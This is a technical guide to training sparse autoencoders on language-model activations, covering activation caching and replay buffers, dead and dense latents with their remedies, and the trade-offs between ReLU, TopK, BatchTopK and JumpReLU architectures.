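It isn't clear how much the shuffling helps. According to SAELens, strongly correlated activations can hurt training. But *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* reports that, surprisingly, three runs on a one-layer model without shuffling seemed better than comparable runs with a shuffled buffer of about 524,000 tokens. Those runs still read their documents in random order, and an earlier test on another model was ambiguous. This is too little evidence to give up shuffling, especially since a buffer needs so few resources, but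 it suggests that a very large buffer isn't worth much effort.

The drawback of streaming is that training SAEs of several widths in separate runs requires generating the same activations each time. *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, a guide from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes a training library that always streams. This lets the library handle very large models and datasets without storing activations, but makes it slower for comparing settings on the same model and text. The guide lists caching as a possible addition. The library can also train SAEs for many layers in one run. One example command trains an SAE on every second layer of Llama 3 8B, using eight GPUs with at most 48 GB of memory each.

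The choice between caching and streaming therefore depends mostly on whether the researcher knows all the settings in advance. If so, one stream can train every SAE at once, and the activations don't need to be saved. GPU memory limits how many SAEs can be trained together, since each 16k-wide SAE for Llama 3.1 8B adds about 2.1 GB, plus temporary results. If the researcher wants to use the results from one SAE to choose the settings for the next, streaming requires running the language model again each time. For the small Pythia model in OpenMOSS's guide, each attempt would take six hours, compared with 30 minutes using cached activations.

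Lieberum and colleagues stored activations on disk so they could vary sparsity separately from other settings and retrain SAEs at will. They say streaming would have been better if they had known the exact combinations of settings beforehand, or if they had lacked disk space or fast disks.

### Replaying a small buffer

Caching and streaming both usually give the SAE new activations at every step. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) tests whether this is necessary. It varies the number of unique activations, U, while fixing the total number the SAE trains on, N, including repeats. For example, with U at 20 million and N at 1.28 billion, the SAE goes through the same data 64 times.

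The main experiment used the residual stream at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, on general web text. The team trained BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 32 active latents, at four widths and three training lengths (128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion activations). For each combination they tried eight buffer sizes, from 1/128 of the training length up to the full length, where no activation repeats, for a total of 96 runs. They measured explained variance on a million tokens that were in none of the buffers.

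Very small buffers did badly. In the shortest runs, a 16k-wide SAE reached an explained variance of 0.580 with one million unique activations and 0.639 with all 128 million. But the gains from a larger buffer soon levelled off. The table shows the smallest buffer that came within 0.005 of the best result in the longest runs. Storing all 1.28 billion activations would take 9.54 TiB.

| Width | Best explained variance | Smallest sufficient buffer | Passes | Disk space |
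|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 0.653 | 20 million | 64 | 152.6 GiB |
| 32k | 0.681 | 40 million | 32 | 305 GiB |
| 64k | 0.703 | 80 million | 16 | 610 GiB |
| 128k | 0.720 | 160 million | 8 | 1.19 TiB |

Across all three training lengths, the sufficient buffer was 8 to 64 times smaller than a full cache. With a tolerance of 0.0025, however, the buffer in the 640-million runs was 4 to 16 times smaller instead of 8 to 32 times.

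Doubling the SAE's width doubled the buffer it needed in these runs. An average latent is active on 32/16,384 of tokens in the narrowest SAE and 32/131,072 in the widest, so the sufficient buffer gives it about 39,000 different examples in both. Once an SAE had trained for long enough, training it further didn't require a larger buffer. The three narrower widths needed the same number of unique activations for 640 million training tokens as for 1.28 billion. It isn't known whether this holds for much longer runs. Lieberum's team trained their 16k-wide SAEs on four billion tokens, about three times the longest run here. If the buffer kept growing in proportion to width, a million-latent SAE would need about 1.3 billion unique activations, or nearly 10 TiB for Llama 3.1 8B.

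### What repetition cannot supply

Repetition helps the SAE fit concepts that are already in the buffer, but it can't add one that is missing. Suppose a concept appears on a fraction p of tokens. If tokens were independent, the chance that a buffer of U activations contains no example of it would be

(1 − p)^U

which is close to e^(−pU) when p is small. For a concept on one token in ten million, a buffer of 20 million has a 14% chance of missing it. For one token in 100 million, the chance is 82%, and it stays at 82% however many times the SAE goes through the buffer. With 1.28 billion fresh activations, it falls to about three in a million. Real tokens aren't independent. A rare concept tends to appear many times in a few documents and nowhere else, which makes a small buffer more likely to miss it than the formula suggests.

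Losing such a rare concept would barely change explained variance, because the concept accounts for almost none of the variation in activations. The million-token test set would probably not contain it either. The loss matters little for a 16k-wide SAE, which is unlikely to dedicate a latent to anything so rare, but it matters more for wider SAEs, which are often trained to find rare concepts.

### How much a repeat is worth

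Koriagin and colleagues fitted a formula that converts a replayed buffer into an equivalent number of fresh activations:

N_eff = U · [1 + R\* · (1 − e^(−R/R\*))]

Here R is the number of repeats after the first pass, N/U − 1, and R\* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. A further repeat is almost as good as new data while R is much smaller than R\*, but adds almost nothing once R is much larger, and N_eff levels off at U · (1 + R\*).

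In the fitted version, R\* = 103.3 · D^(−0.526), where D is the width in thousands of latents. That gives about 24 at 16k and 8 at 128k. Going through 20 million activations 64 times is therefore worth about 465 million fresh ones to the narrow SAE but only about 180 million to the wide one. With N_eff in millions, the predicted explained variance is

EV = 0.760 − 0.328 · D^(−0.486) − 0.440 · N_eff^(−0.477)

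so an SAE loses some explained variance for being narrow and some for having too little data.

The formula's typical error is 0.0048, almost as large as the 0.005 tolerance that defines a sufficient buffer, so it can give only a rough size. It gave the right buffer size for six of the twelve combinations of width and training length, and twice the necessary size for the other six. It was less accurate for wide SAEs that hadn't trained for long enough. A few short pilot runs would be a safer guide for a new model.

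### How well the result holds up

The levelling-off appeared in every setting tested, including 32k-wide SAEs at layers 5 and 25 of Llama 3.1 8B and near the middle of three Qwen3 models. TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs all needed 40 million unique activations in the 640-million runs, although the JumpReLU SAE had about 100 active latents per token instead of 32. SAEs trained on Python code also needed 40 million, but those trained on mathematical text needed 80 million.

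The team also tested 24 of the SAEs on SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for SAE quality. Sparse probing scores hardly changed with buffer size. Scores for automatically written descriptions of the latents were high at every buffer size and varied little, but they came close to their best only with buffers two to four times larger than one would choose based on explained variance.

Absorption didn't fall steadily as the number of unique activations grew, and in the 32k- and 64k-wide SAEs it rose. Absorption occurs when a latent for a general concept stays inactive on some tokens because a latent for a more specific concept activates instead. A buffer chosen for good reconstruction may therefore not be the best one for limiting absorption.

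Each result in the main experiment comes from a single run, with no repeats using different random seeds, so it's hard to say whether a difference of 0.005 between two buffer sizes is real. The broad pattern is much larger than that and appears in every setting, so it is more trustworthy than the result for any particular buffer size.

### Savings in compute

Replay saves compute as well as space, because the language model processes only U tokens instead of N. If C_gen is the cost of generating one activation and C_SAE the cost of training on it once, streaming takes this many times as much compute as replay:

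N · (C_gen + C_SAE) / (U · C_gen + N · C_SAE)

Layer 15 is halfway through Llama 3.1 8B, so generating an activation there takes about 7.0 billion operations. Training a 16k-wide SAE on it takes another 0.8 billion. For a training run of 1.28 billion activations, generating each one fresh takes about 8.5 times as much total compute as replaying 20 million unique activations from a buffer. The ratio falls to 4.7 at a width of 32k, 2.8 at 64k and 1.8 at 128k, because wider SAEs need larger buffers and training them takes up more of the total compute.

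Koriagin and colleagues didn't measure running time, and slow disks could cancel part of the gain from replay. Based on operation counts, an A100 running at 40% of its nominal speed would take about 22 hours for streaming at 16k and 2.6 hours for replay. Replay would need about 1.3 GB per second from the disk to run that fast, and at 500 MB per second it would take about six hours. But a 152.6 GiB buffer fits in the main memory of many GPU servers, so the software could read it from disk once and make the other 63 passes from memory.

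## Dead latents and the compute they waste

The cost estimates so far assume that every latent in a finished SAE contributes, but in many SAEs a large share never activate. A latent is dead if it doesn't activate on any token in a chosen window, so the number of dead latents depends on the window's length. Gao and colleagues used 10 million tokens. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data with known concepts, uses one million samples.

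A short window makes some working latents look dead. By the same formula as for a concept missing from a buffer, a latent that fires on one token in a million would look dead 37% of the time with a window of one million tokens, but about one time in 22,000 with a window of 10 million.

Some latents are useless even though they occasionally fire. In the widest SAEs of *Towards Monosemanticity*, most latents fired very rarely and on nothing recognisable. The February 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's informal research notes, attributes this to the sparsity penalty, which seems to have pushed these latents' activations towards zero before they learned a useful direction. *SynthSAEBench* similarly reports that many of its "dead" latents do fire occasionally, which suggests that training settled on a poor solution.

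A researcher can tell a dead latent from a rare but working one by collecting more text and reading any passages on which it fires. The latent's weights can also help. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) took the dot product of each latent's encoder weights and decoder direction and found that the values cluster near one and near zero. Latents with values near one were more likely to have a close match in a larger SAE (a correlation of 0.65) and tended to have more accurate automatic descriptions (a correlation of 0.32).

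Dense latents, by contrast, fire too often. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (February 2024), Joseph Bloom suggests that most latents in a healthy SAE fire on between one token in 100,000 and one in 1,000. He treats a rate above one in 100 as a warning sign, because such latents are hard to interpret even though they greatly improve reconstruction. Lowering the sparsity penalty keeps more latents alive but also produces more dense ones.

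Dense latents aren't necessarily wasted, however. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, 2025) studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. When they removed these latents' directions from a model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained, it learned almost no dense latents. Removing the same number of ordinary directions didn't have this effect. Some dense latents track a token's position in the sentence or whether it is a content word, which a model needs to represent all the time. But the team could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and suspects some are noisy mixtures of sparse concepts.

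### Why latents die

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in the weight would affect the loss. For latent i, with encoder weights w_i, bias b_i and strength f_i, the gradients on one token are

encoder weights: (∂loss/∂f_i) · σ′(w_i · x + b_i) · x

decoder direction: (∂loss/∂x̂) · f_i

When a latent is inactive, its activation f_i and the slope σ′ are both zero, so neither its encoder nor its decoder weights change. If it is inactive on every token, it can recover only if something else changes, such as the bias that many SAEs subtract from their input. In a TopK SAE, a latent can also be dead because other latents always have larger pre-activations, and it may become active again if those shrink.

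A high learning rate or a strong sparsity penalty can make latents stop firing during training. Others are dead before training begins, as Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) show in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. Suppose one coordinate of the activations is always close to 1,000, while the others vary by about one. A latent with a starting weight of 0.01 on that coordinate gets about +10 from it on every token and always fires, while a latent with a weight of −0.01 gets about −10 and never fires.

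They measure this imbalance with γ, the length of the average activation divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For a randomly initialised SAE with no TopK rule, the expected share of dead latents over 100,000 tokens is

P(dead) = Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This gives about 0.001% at γ = 1 and 20% at γ = 5, and it approaches 50% as γ grows. TopK makes the problem much worse. With 8,192 latents, of which 64 may be active, the corresponding formula gives about 94% at γ = 5. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of latents that never rose above zero and 0.89 with the share that never made the top k.

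This matters less for language models, where Simon and colleagues could always train an SAE with no dead latents. But the same settings left 72% of latents dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules.

### What dead latents cost

If training an SAE with M latents takes C units of compute and a share f of the latents are dead, the compute per live latent is C / (M(1 − f)), or 1/(1 − f) times what it would be if all were alive. It rises by a quarter when 20% are dead, doubles at 50%, and is ten times as high at 90%. Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, but Gao and colleagues note that only 12 million were alive, so each live latent took 2.8 times as much compute as it would have with no dead latents.

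Eliminating dead latents would reduce total compute less for narrow SAEs, because most of their compute goes to running the language model. If half the latents in the 16,384-wide SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B were dead, an SAE of half the width with no dead latents would need only about 9% less compute in total. At a width of 1,048,576, the reduction would be about 47%. Gao and colleagues' zero-skipping routines also cut a dead latent's arithmetic to a sixth, but the latent still takes up its full share of memory, both in training and for everyone who later downloads the SAE.

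### Resampling and ghost gradients

Resampling gives dead latents new weights partway through training. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes a recent version. For each latent that hasn't fired, the software picks a random activation and computes the SAE's reconstruction error on it. It scales this error vector to length one and makes it the latent's new decoder direction, so the latent now points towards something the SAE was failing to reconstruct. The latent's encoder weights are set to a tenth of this unit vector, and its bias is set to zero.

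The loss jumps after each round of resampling, so training has to continue until it settles again. Anthropic found that more than half the latents in very large SAEs could easily be dead despite resampling.

In January 2024, Anthropic proposed ghost gradients as a replacement. These add a term to the loss that gives dead latents a gradient without resetting them:

1. Run the SAE as usual and compute its reconstruction error.
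2. Run it again using only the latents that have been silent for two million tokens, with an exponential function in place of the usual activation function. An exponential is always positive and always has a slope, so even a latent far below zero receives a gradient.
3. Scale the result to half the length of the error from step 1.
4. Measure how far this result is from the error, scale that quantity to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss, and add it to the total.

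The extra pass roughly doubles the SAE's compute. By the formula above, it is worthwhile only if it revives latents in an SAE where more than half would otherwise be dead, as was the case in Anthropic's largest SAEs.

Anthropic stopped using ghost gradients within a few months. In February, it reported that they gave large gains on one-layer models but made little difference on larger ones. By March, after other changes and bug fixes, it no longer saw meaningful improvements from several of its earlier techniques, and it added notes to previous issues that its views on ghost gradients had changed. In April, it published a recipe with neither resampling nor ghost gradients, which left fewer than 1% of latents dead over a window of 10 million samples.

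### Warm-up and initialisation

That recipe is meant to prevent latents from dying. The sparsity coefficient λ starts at zero and rises over the first 5% of training, so latents can learn useful directions before the penalty reaches full strength. Similarly, a learning-rate warm-up keeps the first updates small, so they are less likely to push a latent below zero on every token.

The recipe also initializes the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so each latent's encoder weights start as a copy of its decoder direction. A latent then fires most strongly on activations that point in its decoder direction, so when it fires, it is likely to reduce the error from the first step. The two sets of weights can diverge during training. Keeping them tied throughout training also reduces the number of dead latents, but Brzozowski and Chung found that it makes reconstruction worse.

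Simon and colleagues recommend starting the bias that the SAE subtracts from its input at the centre of the activations, which removes the constant offset that leaves latents dead at the start. On ESM3, a protein model, this reduced the share of latents that were dead before training from 83% to almost zero. It also improved the finished SAEs. An SAE that started this way with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an ordinary one with 8,192 latents captured 73.

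### The auxiliary loss

Gao and colleagues combined the transposed encoder with an auxiliary loss, a simpler relative of ghost gradients. If e = x − x̂ is the SAE's error on a token, the software takes the dead latents with the highest values, typically 512 of them, and uses them to produce an estimate ê of that error. The full loss is then

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

with α typically 1/32. Dead latents therefore learn to reconstruct whatever the live ones miss. The method reuses the encoder's forward pass, so it adds only about 10% to the compute, and it pays for itself if it revives latents in an SAE that would otherwise be more than about 9% dead.

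In tests on GPT-2 small with two million latents, up to 90% of latents died without any remedy. With both remedies, only 7% were dead in a 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the models and SAE sizes differ, but the tests indicate that the remedies account for most of the reduction.

The auxiliary loss can't revive a latent that is below zero on every token, because the loss's estimate ê still sets negative values to zero and the latent gets no gradient. Simon and colleagues found that the loss mainly stops more latents from falling below zero during training, which is why it helps at moderate γ but does little at γ of 30 or more.

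### Recent recipes and results

By January 2025, Anthropic had switched to a different recipe (*Circuits Updates*, 2025). It sets each latent's starting bias so that about 10,000 latents fire on each token, then raises the sparsity penalty throughout training. A small extra penalty gives latents a gradient on every token where they don't fire. Anthropic calls this extra penalty extremely helpful but doesn't report what share of latents were dead.

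Brzozowski and Chung instead force the product of each latent's encoder weights and decoder direction to equal one throughout training. This constraint needs no auxiliary loss and adds no settings to tune. About 20% of the latents in their ordinary SAEs were dead, even with warm-up for both the learning rate and the sparsity penalty. Each run used 50 million tokens and took about 13 minutes on one H100, so a researcher could repeat the comparison on another model with little compute.

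*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) tested the auxiliary loss on SAEs for text embeddings, vectors that represent whole passages. The table compares its results with those from the other 2026 papers.

| Work | SAE | Remedy | Dead without it | Dead with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Explanations that Transfer* | Gemini embeddings, 9,216 latents, 64 active | Auxiliary loss | 29% | 0.4% |
| *Explanations that Transfer* | The same, 128 active | Auxiliary loss | 14% | 2% |
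| Brzozowski and Chung | Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, 4,096 latents | Fixed encoder–decoder product | about 20% | near 0% |
| Simon and colleagues | ESM3, layer 24 | Auxiliary loss | about 75% | about 25% |
| Simon and colleagues | ESM3, layer 24 | Bias starts at the centre | about 75% | near 0% |

The papers use different models and different windows for counting a latent as dead, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows. Dead latents are still common without a remedy, but a remedy that takes little compute now removes nearly all of them in most settings.

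Dead latents remain a problem in very sparse SAEs. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) used the auxiliary loss and found that SAEs with few active latents needed much more data to revive their dead ones, especially when the SAE was wide, and that some never fully recovered. In *SynthSAEBench*, the share of dead latents rose at an L0 of 15 despite the auxiliary loss, particularly in Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested subsets of their latents to reconstruct the input separately. Training each subset's dead latents to reconstruct that subset's own error reduced the problem.

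### Joseph Bloom's GPT-2 runs

Bloom's project shows how hard it can be to tell whether a remedy for dead latents works. He released 12 SAEs for GPT-2 small, one for the residual stream at each layer, which became a starting point for later public tools. A week earlier, he had trained one SAE with about 50,000 latents on a billion tokens, with three rounds of resampling. That run took 20 hours and cost about $10 on an A6000, a workstation GPU. The new SAEs had about 25,000 latents each and took three hours each to train on 300 million tokens. At the same hourly price, that is about $1.50 per SAE, or $18 for all 12.

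The SAEs performed well on summary metrics. Explained variance was between 91% and 99%, and replacing the activations with their reconstructions raised the model's loss from 3.3 to at most 3.57. In the last six layers, every latent was alive. Bloom attributed much of this success to ghost gradients, which seemed to keep so many latents alive that he could use a smaller SAE and skip resampling.

Within a day of publication, a reader found a bug in Bloom's code. Ghost gradients are supposed to apply an exponential to a dead latent's pre-activation value, but the code set negative values to zero first. Every dead latent therefore had a value of exp(0) = 1 on every token, whatever its encoder weights were. Because this value was constant, the encoder weights received no gradient, and the method couldn't revive dead latents as intended.

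Bloom then ran further tests and concluded that the later layers had few dead latents simply because he had reduced the number of latents. He had made that change after he thought ghost gradients were working, and the resulting improvement hid the bug. A correct version of ghost gradients reduced the number of dead latents further.

The shorter training time doesn't show that ghost gradients worked either. Using half as many latents and 30% of the tokens cuts the SAE's arithmetic by a factor of about 6.7, which matches the drop from 20 hours to three. The pattern of dead latents across layers had another possible cause. Bloom used the same sparsity coefficient in every layer, but activations grow larger in later layers, so the penalty had less effect there. In the first three layers, where the penalty had more effect, 17% to 20% of latents were dead.

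Bloom also introduced a learning-rate warm-up and started the decoder bias at the geometric median of the activations, which is less sensitive to extreme values than the mean. Anthropic had recommended this starting point from the beginning, but he hadn't implemented it. As a result, his earlier SAEs contained dense latents, which made their statistics look deceptively good.

The same month, Anthropic found that its own ghost gradients code treated every latent as dead at the start of training. Fixing this bug made the training loss worse. Neither bug showed up in the usual quality metrics. One more three-hour run with ghost gradients switched off would have cost Bloom about $1.50 and shown that they made little difference, but someone would still have had to read the code to find out why.

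## Architecture choices and what each one costs to train

SAE architectures differ mainly in how they determine which latents are active. They all compute pre-activations, z = W_enc x + b_enc, and set most of them to zero. With TopK and BatchTopK, the user sets L0 directly, so one run is enough to reach a chosen L0. With an L1 penalty or JumpReLU, the user sets a penalty strength and sees the resulting L0 only after training, so reaching a chosen L0 usually takes several runs.

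We can compare the rules on an SAE with five latents whose pre-activations on one token are z = (2.0, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, −0.5).

### ReLU with an L1 penalty

The oldest of these designs keeps every positive pre-activation and penalises the sum of the strengths:

f_i = max(0, z_i)

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

In the example, f = (2.0, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0), so four latents are active and the penalty is 3.8λ. The rule sets only the negative value to zero, so training has to push the pre-activations of unneeded latents below zero.

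The L1 penalty also weakens latents that should be active. Suppose an activation contains an amount a of some latent's direction, which has length one and doesn't overlap with the other active directions. If the SAE gives that latent strength f, the latent contributes (a − f)² + λf to the loss, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. With a = 2.0 and λ = 0.4, the loss is smallest at a strength of 1.8, so more training won't correct the error. As *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out, the strengths in an L1 SAE systematically understate how strongly a concept is present.

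Gao and colleagues measured this shrinkage by freezing the directions and the choice of active latents in trained SAEs, then searching for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. The best strengths tended to be higher than the SAE's own in ReLU SAEs, but not in TopK SAEs. Correcting the strengths closed only part of the reconstruction gap between the two designs, so shrinkage isn't the only problem with L1.

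Another problem is that a latent's pre-activation can be slightly positive even when its concept is absent, as *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) illustrates with a toy model. If the fourth latent's 0.3 is such a false positive, training can remove it by lowering the latent's bias by 0.3, but its activation will then also be 0.3 too low whenever the concept is present. The newer rules can drop small values without changing large ones.

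The user has to choose λ, how gradually to introduce it, and the learning rate. The training step is as simple as in any SAE, so the extra work is in searching for λ. Gao's team tried five values of λ and four learning rates for their ReLU baseline on GPT-2 small. They couldn't get an L0 of exactly 128, so they had to interpolate between runs to compare it with TopK. At that L0, TopK reconstructed activations better, and the gap grew with SAE width.

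### TopK

TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token:

f = TopK(z)

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α · (auxiliary loss for dead latents)

With k = 2, the example gives f = (2.0, 0.9, 0, 0, 0). The user chooses k, which is 100 by default in SAELens. The auxiliary loss also has settings, but Gao and colleagues found that training isn't very sensitive to them.

The main weakness of a TopK SAE is that every token gets exactly k latents. If k is 2, the SAE drops the third latent even when it reflects a real concept, and a token with only one concept still gets two latents. "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" (Gao et al., 2024) lists this as a limitation and suggests controlling the average number of latents per token instead.

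Users who set L0 directly also still have to decide which value to use. In GPT-2 small, where activations have 768 dimensions, SAEs with k = 512 learned many latents that fired very often and were noticeably harder to interpret. Their reconstruction error also depended much less on width.

TopK takes slightly longer per step than ReLU because it must find the largest values among thousands or millions of latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used an approximate search, which was much faster than an exact one and gave similar results.

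### BatchTopK

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the limit to a whole batch. For a batch of B tokens, the SAE keeps the B × k largest pre-activations, wherever they occur:

f_i = z_i if z_i ≥ τ, otherwise 0

Here τ is the (B × k)th largest value in the batch. Current versions, such as the one in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), set negative values to zero first.

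Suppose the example token shares a batch with a second token whose pre-activations are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, −0.3, −0.8). With k = 2, the SAE keeps the four largest of the ten values, which are 2.0, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. The first token gets three latents and the second gets one, for an average of two.

In one of Bussmann's BatchTopK SAEs, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. The special token at the start of a text, which carries little information, had very few. At the same L0, BatchTopK generally reconstructed activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and raised the language model's loss less.

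The settings and auxiliary loss are the same as for TopK, but the search for the largest values covers the whole batch. With 4,096 tokens, 16,384 latents and k = 100, this means picking 409,600 values out of 67 million.

The rule causes a problem after training because a token's active latents depend on the other tokens in the batch. The same sentence can therefore activate different latents in different batches. If the second token in the example had pre-activations of (3.0, 2.5, 2.2, 1.1, 0.4), the first token would keep only one latent instead of three.

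Bussmann and colleagues solve this by averaging the smallest value that the SAE keeps in each of many batches to get a fixed threshold, θ. After training, a latent is active whenever its pre-activation exceeds θ. This is the JumpReLU rule with the same threshold for every latent, so SAELens saves BatchTopK SAEs as JumpReLU SAEs, which work on batches of any size.

Someone who downloads an SAE therefore can't tell from the label "JumpReLU" how it was trained. Its L0 on new text will also be only roughly k, because more latents exceed a fixed threshold on some texts than on others.

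### JumpReLU

A true JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent and pays a fixed price, λ, for each active one:

f_i = z_i if z_i > θ_i, otherwise 0

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active latents)

With thresholds of (0.5, 1.0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5), the example gives f = (2.0, 0, 0.6, 0, 0) and a penalty of 2λ. The third latent is active and the second isn't, even though the second has a larger pre-activation, which can't happen with TopK. The penalty depends only on the number of active latents, so it doesn't shrink their activations.

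The thresholds are hard to learn because ordinary training follows gradients, and on any single token a threshold's gradient is zero except where the latent's output jumps. The third latent, for example, has a pre-activation of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.4. Raising the threshold to 0.41 doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero. Raising it past 0.6 makes the output jump from 0.6 to 0.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues get around this by considering the average loss over many tokens. It changes smoothly, because each small rise in a threshold switches the latent off on a few more tokens. The gradient of the average loss is

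(I − λ) · p(θ_i)

where p(θ_i) measures how often the latent's pre-activation falls close to its threshold, and I is the average increase in squared error from switching the latent off on such a token. If switching it off adds 0.04 to the error but saves a penalty of 0.1, the gradient is negative and training raises the threshold.

Almost no token falls exactly on the threshold, so the software uses all tokens within a small window around it. The width of the window, ε, is called the bandwidth. When z_i is within ε/2 of θ_i, the software substitutes these values for the true derivatives:

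∂f_i/∂θ_i ≈ −θ_i/ε

∂(number of active latents)/∂θ_i ≈ −1/ε

Both are zero outside the window. The SAE's output still has its jump, and only the gradient calculation uses the substitutes. This technique is called a straight-through estimator. With a threshold of 0.4 and a bandwidth of 0.1, tokens with pre-activations between 0.35 and 0.45 affect the threshold, but the example token, at 0.6, doesn't.

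Lieberum and colleagues explain that a poor choice of bandwidth can harm the SAE. If the window is too narrow, so few tokens fall inside it that the gradient is mostly noise. The thresholds then fail to train, and the SAE never becomes sparse. If the window is too wide, the gradient is steady but biased by tokens far from the threshold. The SAE is then sparse but reconstructs activations less well than it could.

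Both Google teams used a bandwidth of 0.001, which worked across models, layers and sites, after scaling activations to an average squared length of one. Anthropic's convention is an average length of √d, which is 48 for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, so the equivalent bandwidth would be about 0.048. Copying a bandwidth without checking the scaling can therefore make it wrong by a factor of nearly 50.

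### Tokens and runs for JumpReLU

SAELens's recommendation of two billion tokens is for this original JumpReLU loss. An earlier version of the SAELens guide recommended at least two billion, and ideally four billion, at the default bandwidth. If L0 hasn't fallen by the end of training, the current guide suggests increasing the bandwidth and possibly the starting threshold.

The narrow window probably explains much of this need for data. If one token in 100,000 falls inside a latent's window, only about one in 24 batches of 4,096 tokens contains such a token. A run of 200 million tokens would include about 2,000 useful examples for training that latent's threshold, and a run of two billion would include about 20,000. Low-precision optimiser state can slow the training of thresholds further.

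Bussmann's team trained JumpReLU SAEs on one billion tokens, so two billion isn't a strict minimum. They tuned the penalty to bring L0 close to their targets, and the table shows the values of λ they used.

| Target L0 | λ on GPT-2 small | λ on Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| 32 | 0.0018 | 0.005 |
| 64 | 0.0008 | 0.001 |

Lowering L0 from 64 to 16 required a sparsity penalty five times as large on GPT-2 small but 20 times as large on Gemma 2 2B, so the penalty values for one model are a poor guide to those for another. For BatchTopK, the team set k directly to 16, 32 or 64.

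Searching for the right sparsity penalty can take much longer than the final run. Each two-billion-token run of the 16k-wide Gemma 2 2B SAE takes about 11 hours on an A100, so trying three penalties one after another would take about 33 hours if the language model had to produce the activations each time. Training all three SAEs side by side on the same activations would take about 15 hours. A BatchTopK SAE trained on 500 million tokens, a common amount in recent comparisons, would take under three hours and have the intended L0 on the first run.

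An imprecise L0 also makes it harder to compare architectures. When Rajamanoharan's team tested how interpretable their SAEs were, they picked those with an L0 closest to 20, 75 and 150. Bussmann's team objected that this meant directly comparing SAEs with significantly different sparsity.

JumpReLU can aim for a chosen L0 with a different penalty, however. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tried

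λ · (L0/L0_target − 1)²

which is zero when the SAE reaches its target and grows as it moves away in either direction. With a target of 50, an L0 of 75 gives a penalty of 0.25λ. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the trained SAEs ended up close to their targets and reconstructed activations about as well as those trained with the usual penalty. So the need to search for λ comes from the usual loss, and JumpReLU itself doesn't require it. The thresholds still have to be trained through the jump, so the bandwidth matters just as much.

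At a given L0, JumpReLU reconstructed Gemma 2 9B activations at least as well as TopK, and often slightly better, after eight billion tokens of training. Each training step is also simpler because JumpReLU needs no auxiliary loss or search for the largest values. Results against BatchTopK are mixed. In Bussmann's comparison, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error and delta loss on GPT-2 small. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error at every L0, but JumpReLU had lower delta loss at L0 values of 32 and 64. That comparison used one billion training tokens, fewer than SAELens recommends, so longer training might have helped JumpReLU.

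### Anthropic's tanh penalty

Anthropic's 2025 recipe also uses JumpReLU but replaces the count of active latents with a smooth function of their strengths. For directions of length one, the penalty is

λ Σ tanh(c · f_i)

where c is usually 4. The tanh function rises steeply from zero and then levels off at one. A latent with a strength of 0.05 adds about 0.20λ, one at 0.6 adds 0.98λ, and one at 2.0 adds almost exactly λ. The penalty therefore comes close to counting the strong latents, and it barely shrinks them because the curve is flat there.

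The tanh curve is steep for weak latents, so the penalty directly pushes down their encoder weights. The original penalty affects only the thresholds, so reconstruction error alone trains the other weights. This may be why SAELens describes the tanh version as a bit easier to train. However, it has more settings, as the library's example configurations show.

| Setting | Original loss | Tanh loss |
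|---|---|---|
| Sparsity coefficient, λ | 5 | 5 |
| Bandwidth | 0.01 | 2.0 |
| Starting threshold | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Tanh scale, c | none | 4 |
| Coefficient of the extra penalty for inactive latents | none | 0.000003 |
| Sparsity warm-up | not specified | the whole run |
| Learning-rate decay | not specified | the last 20% of the run |

The values in the last column are a reasonable starting point, but a user still has to adjust λ to reach a particular L0. The warm-up lasts for the whole run, so λ reaches its full value only at the end. An L0 measured halfway through is therefore a poor guide to the final one.

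### Matryoshka BatchTopK and absorption

All the rules so far reward sparsity, which can distort what the latents represent. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as Lily. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a new latent fired on that name instead. This effect, called absorption, makes the general latent unreliable. A researcher who used it to find every female name would miss Lily without any warning.

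Absorption happens because it saves an active latent. Suppose the activation for "Lily" is g + s, where g is the direction for female names in general, s is specific to Lily, and the two are perpendicular unit vectors. An SAE could reconstruct this activation perfectly with two latents, one for g and one for s. It could also reconstruct it perfectly with a single latent that points along g + s, leaving the general one off. A wider SAE has more room for such specific latents, so absorption tends to get worse with width.

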